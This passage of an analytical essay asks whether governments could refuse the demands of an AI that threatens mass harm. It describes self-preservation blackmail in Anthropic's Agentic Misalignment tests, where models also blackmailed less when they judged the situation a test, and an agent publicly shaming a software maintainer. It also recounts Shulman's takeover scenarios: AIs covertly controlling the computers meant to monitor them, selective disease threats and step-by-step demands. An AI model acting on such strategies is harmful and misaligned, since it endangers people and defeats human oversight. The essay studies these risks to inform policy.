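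A patient AI might not threaten anyone either. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, published in June 2023, Patel interviewed the AI researcher Carl Shulman about how an AI takeover could happen. Shulman described systems that secretly control the computers meant to monitor them while people keep building factories, robots and automated weapons. The systems would only have to wait until the weapons stopped obeying human orders. In Shulman's account, threats come from an AI that acts before all this exists. It might act early because newer models are about to replace it, or because waiting increases the risk of discovery.

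An AI at that stage would still need people to run power stations, make chips and build its robots, so killing most of them would damage its own prospects. Shulman thinks this protection is temporary, since an AI might eventually develop compact equipment that could rebuild an industrial economy without human workers. He adds that rebuilding this way would take either a very large installation or technology far beyond today's.

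In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even an all-powerful AI with no concern for people might keep them alive and productive. It could seize everything at once, which would leave people little reason to produce more, or it could take a moderate share every year, like a tax. Suppose seizing everything brings in 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while taxing brings in 40 every year. Taxing then yields 60 less this year but 30 more in each later year. The AI does better to tax if it values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's, and Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. In this account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI cares little about the future.

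The argument depends on an AI gaining more from taxing people than from replacing them. If robots could produce 50 a year with the land and electricity that people use, an AI collecting 40 in tax would gain by replacing them. Thompson answers that the AI's own computing power would have better uses than mining zinc, so it would leave such work to humans. This is a good reason for the AI to trade with people who are already there, but a weaker reason to let them keep resources that machines could use more productively.

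Killing everyone would also be difficult. A Scientific American article examined several ways an AI might cause human extinction and concluded that none could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. An open threat therefore seems most likely from an AI that can already kill a great many people, still needs the rest, and would lose too much by waiting.

### Could a government commit itself to refusing?

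*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay from a website about preventing large-scale suffering, discusses when threats like this work. In its example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains her nothing, so the threat works only if he believes she would press it anyway. Bob can protect himself by publicly promising never to give in, and the essay cites American ransom policy as an example.

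Bob could also have a button. If it destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to use it after she uses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500. A government's equivalent might be a plan to destroy data centres. Shulman doubts that retaliation would deter an AI as well as it deters a state. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a system during training, so the system may not care what happens to any one copy as long as others survive.

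An AI might be able to predict human decisions far better than people can predict the AI's. This could help people, because a commitment deters only those who can tell that it is real. A government that could not give in could easily convince such an AI of this, so the AI would have little reason to threaten it.

However, most governments can give in, and a good predictor would know when. In the hostage game, a government that would concede one time in four was safe from the ransom-seeker because he couldn't tell when it would concede. An AI that could tell would make its threat on those occasions, and the policy wouldn't deter it. A no-concessions policy that relies partly on bluff would therefore be much less useful against an AI than against a kidnapper.

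Some decision theorists think Bob should choose the best policy in advance and keep to it, even after he sees that Alice's threat is serious. If she can predict that he won't pay, she has no reason to threaten him. But Alice could just as well commit to her threat first and leave Bob to conclude that he should pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats this as an open question, even for two parties who can predict each other perfectly.

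### Comparing an AI with kidnappers and states

| | Kidnapper | Hostile state | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it demand? | Money, prisoners, sometimes a policy change | Territory, a policy change or surrender | Perhaps computing power, freedom from shutdown, or control |
| Do people believe the threat? | Usually, because the hostage is missing | It depends on its forces and on what an attack would cost it | Probably not without a demonstration |
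| Do people believe the assurance? | Sometimes, if the group has a record of releasing people | Rarely, unless allies guarantee it | It has no record, and nobody can reliably check its intentions |
| Can it repeat the demand? | Yes, after seizing someone else | Yes, while its army is in place | Yes, at once, while it keeps the weapon |
| Does it gain from a refusal? | Often, if it wants publicity | Sometimes, if it can then take what it wants | Only if it is better off with fewer people |

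A government would first have to work out who was threatening it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack. The players wanted to know above all who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They favoured military moves in Asia if China was responsible, but if an AI was, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop it from spreading. A message signed by an AI would not prove that an AI had sent it, since a criminal could write one. The American officials who checked nuclear threats met only hoaxes for two decades, and officials who received an ultimatum signed by an AI would have good reason to suspect another hoax.

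An AI could prove its power by attacking, as the German air force did at Rotterdam. An attack would convince people that the AI could kill, but would also make them angrier and less likely to trust its promises. Patel suggested a harmless demonstration, such as an infection that turned everyone blue. This would show what the AI could do but give little evidence that it would carry out its threat.

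An AI's assurance would be even harder to believe. Even if one copy of a system kept its word, people might wonder whether the promise bound other copies, or a later version with different goals. The AI would have similar doubts about people, who could promise not to switch it off and then break that promise as soon as it gave up its weapon. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that treating AI systems as property pushes them towards seizing power, because they can't own anything or enforce a contract. If Salib is right, laws that let an AI keep what it bargained for would make peaceful deals more attractive to it.

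A kidnapper can prove that he has kept his side of a deal by sending the hostage home. If an AI's weapon were a set of instructions, the AI could not easily prove that it had given the weapon up, because it could have kept a copy. People would therefore remain under threat after each payment.

An AI would probably gain no useful publicity from a refusal, but it might still benefit from carrying out the threat, either because dead people can't resist it or because other governments would then take it more seriously. If it would benefit from killing people whatever they did, a concession would save nobody, and the AI would resemble the killers in Laster's thesis.

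### Three possible demands

A demand for **more computing power** is the one most like a ransom. A government could grant it in small amounts through a private company and call it a commercial contract, much as American officials described missile sales to Iran as diplomacy. A data centre costs some money and harms nobody directly, so the case for agreeing would look strong if a city were at risk. But computing power would make the AI more capable, as the $50 million ransom in Mali made a militant group stronger. Governments could keep some control by leasing the machines and controlling the power supply, but only if the AI had not also demanded an end to attempts to shut it down.

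An AI that demanded an end to shutdown attempts would be trying to deter an action, as Russia was with its nuclear warnings to the countries arming Ukraine. Those countries could delay weapons without announcing a concession. Officials who feared an AI's retaliation could similarly order another study of the risks and leave the AI running. Shulman asks whether a government would destroy the server farms if the AI had shown it could kill most of the country's citizens, and thinks the question "might give a lot of pause".

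Goldstein thinks an off-switch is unusually hard to bargain over, because the side that gets its way also becomes stronger. States have the same difficulty bargaining over high ground that would give either side a military advantage. People who can switch the AI off can enforce any other agreement with it, but if they promise not to switch it off, they have much less to bargain with next time.

A demand for **control of government** would resemble the German ultimatums of 1939 and 1940, or the proposals for a Russian-controlled government that most Ukrainians rejected in survey experiments. Most of the leaders who surrendered expected to lose control anyway, so leaders would probably be much more likely to give in to an AI if it had already won, or could convince them that it had.

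An AI might not have to demand everything openly. Thompson's tax-collecting AI might find it easier to leave ministers, courts and parliaments in place, as the Germans did in Denmark. It could insist on approving a few decisions, which the usual people would still announce on television.

### How an AI might get its way

Patel suggested to Shulman that a government would rather see most of its population die than lose all power to an AI. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true. If they accepted, they would stay alive and might find a way to catch up. He called this only "a starting bargaining position", which would not give the AI control of the world but could hold off many of the measures people might take against it.

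No kidnapper has ever been able to threaten most of a country's population. An AI that could do so might also be able to spare people selectively. Shulman describes one that has developed a deadly disease and a way to protect people from it, so that those who surrender survive while everyone else dies. People who had seen their neighbours surrender and live would have evidence that the AI keeps its promise to spare those who surrender. Danes and Czechs had no such evidence when their leaders gave in.

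Speed would also favour the AI. Goldstein notes that machines can decide far faster than people and force people to respond quickly, and that people make more mistakes when hurried. A cabinet with an hour to reply would have no more chance to consult the public than the leaders who surrendered in 1939 and 1940.

An AI could make its threat to one leader in private. Shulman suggests that an AI with access to enough computer systems could locate leaders and threaten their lives, or offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind. Each government would have to worry that a rival might accept such an offer. As a precedent, Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which local allies made up most of the conquering force. The Spanish gradually subjugated those allies as well.

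Small first demands would make refusal look unreasonable. Suppose a government would fight rather than give up a tenth of its remaining power at once, and the AI asks for 5 per cent of what remains each time. Each demand is too small to fight over, but after conceding 14 of them the government has less than half the power it started with. The government would have been wiser to refuse the first demand, when it was strongest, even though that demand seemed least worth a war.

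### Why people might refuse

Distrust could make even a huge threat less effective. If people think an AI will kill them whatever they do, or will soon make another demand, they gain little by conceding. Abrahms made much the same point about terrorist groups. Decades of films about murderous machines, and warnings from AI researchers, have given people plenty of reasons to expect the worst from an AI.

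People may also hate a machine more easily than a human enemy. Goldstein expects many people to see AI systems as outsiders and warns that leaders might scapegoat them for unemployment. A leader who compromised with an AI might therefore find it very hard to explain why.

The best reason to refuse is that a surrender might be permanent. Occupied countries in the Second World War could hope that an ally would free them, and most were eventually freed. Shulman thinks an AI that controlled a country could watch everyone through phones and cameras and stop any rebellion before it started. People who believed this would have to resist before the AI took control. Comparing only the deaths from each choice would leave out every later generation that lived under the AI's rule.

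An AI that still needed workers would have another weakness. Thompson describes people who produce only enough to live on, so that there is nothing worth stealing. An AI with other ways to use its time would then do best to pay them in advance for anything more. A general strike could work in the same way if people could keep it up under threat, but not against an AI whose machines could replace the strikers.

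Having many governments could also help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many parties may be harder to extort than one if they agree to punish a threat against any of them. Each would be tempted to let the others take the risk, though, so they would probably have to make the agreement before the threat arrived.

### Resistance without a nation

Much of the resistance described in earlier sections drew on nationalism. Ukrainians, for example, were defending a language, a state and places they knew.

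An AI might take no territory and send no soldiers, and people would still have their own language and flag. The demand might come from a system that their own country had built and that millions of them used at work. Without a foreign occupier, it is unclear what would turn private resentment into the organised refusal that nationalism has often produced.

Nationalism could also work in the AI's favour. A government might accept the AI's help if it feared a rival more, which is the kind of deal Shulman describes. But people might resist an AI built abroad as they would a foreign invader. The players in the American exercises wondered early on whether China was behind the attack. Loyalty to humanity might replace loyalty to a nation, but nobody knows how much people would endure for it, because humanity has never had an outside enemy.

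### What AI systems have done so far

The clearest evidence that an AI might coerce people comes from laboratory tests. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In one test, a model that managed a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of trials. These models were making the second of the three demands on a tiny scale, since they threatened only one man's reputation.

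The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a version where Claude had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of trials where it said the situation was real, but in fewer than 7 per cent where it said it was a test. Hooper, in an opinion blog, summarises the sceptics' view that such results come from contrived experiments, then argues that finding them across different developers points to a deeper tendency. The similarity suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company, but it doesn't show how often a model would face such a situation outside a laboratory, or how often it would then act this way.

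Results also depend on what researchers count as blackmail. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that researchers had rewarded for misbehaving, counted blackmail only if the model contacted the person directly and implied that it would release the information unless the person complied. Considering blackmail didn't count, and neither did reporting the affair to somebody else.

AI systems have also put pressure on real people. In February 2026, a volunteer who helped maintain a widely used piece of software rejected code from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name, apparently to shame him into accepting the code, but he still refused. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted other recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own.

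None of these tests or incidents involved a threat of mass death to back a demand. They show that AI systems sometimes use pressure to achieve their goals, but they provide almost no evidence about how a government or a frightened public would respond. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in a passage reproduced by the online catalogue PromptRiskDB, expect more cases of this smaller kind. An AI might threaten to reveal private information gathered through surveillance, or attack other AI systems that work on people's behalf.

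The February 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Models have improved greatly since then. Axios also lists experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from far below the risk of nuclear war to 99.99 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, calls all such figures wild guesses.

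Polls show widespread public unease about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. In a survey that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. People who want to prevent such an AI would not necessarily refuse its demands once it existed, because the same fear could lead them either to defy it or to obey it.

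### What governments and companies have prepared for

In October 2026, news spread of an exclusive Axios report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Curi (2026) wrote that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. A person misusing AI or a group of AI agents out of human control could cause it. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

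The companies were mainly preparing for public anger and the laws that might follow, and they put much of their effort into educating members of Congress. Curi does not mention any plan for answering an AI's demands. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises covered a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

By then, members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence, pausing the development of advanced AI, and requiring an off-switch on advanced systems. Members of both parties and some companies supported the off-switch, although Curi notes that experts doubted anyone could turn off every AI system. Executives thought no regulation could pass at the time. A working off-switch would be a form of denial, because it could stop an AI from carrying out its threat, but an AI might also use threats to get it removed.

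Officials have rehearsed some related crises. In exercises that Smith and colleagues ran in 2025, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents had caused it, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents made no demands, and nobody knew their goals. The players wanted to understand the agents' motives and find a way to communicate with them. They also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it and said the country had no plan for such an attack. Two of the four groups discussed how the public would react, including whether people would panic and how they might try to protect themselves.

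Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. So the exercises are better evidence of what experts think is missing than of what a real cabinet would do. Because the agents asked for nothing, the players never had to choose between a concession and more deaths.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each group of 15 to 20 played a cabinet whose country had paid for an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. The officials had not agreed in advance on what counts as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. An AI that set a short deadline could exploit that delay.

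Other preparations have been more general. In March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), a RAND expert said policymakers needed to think about how to respond to an AI that became an independent actor and might resist being turned off. That spring, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a day of AI scenarios. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on the event by the think tank CIGI, urged governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios at once. No government appears to have published a plan for an AI that makes demands, or said whether its policy on concessions would apply to one.
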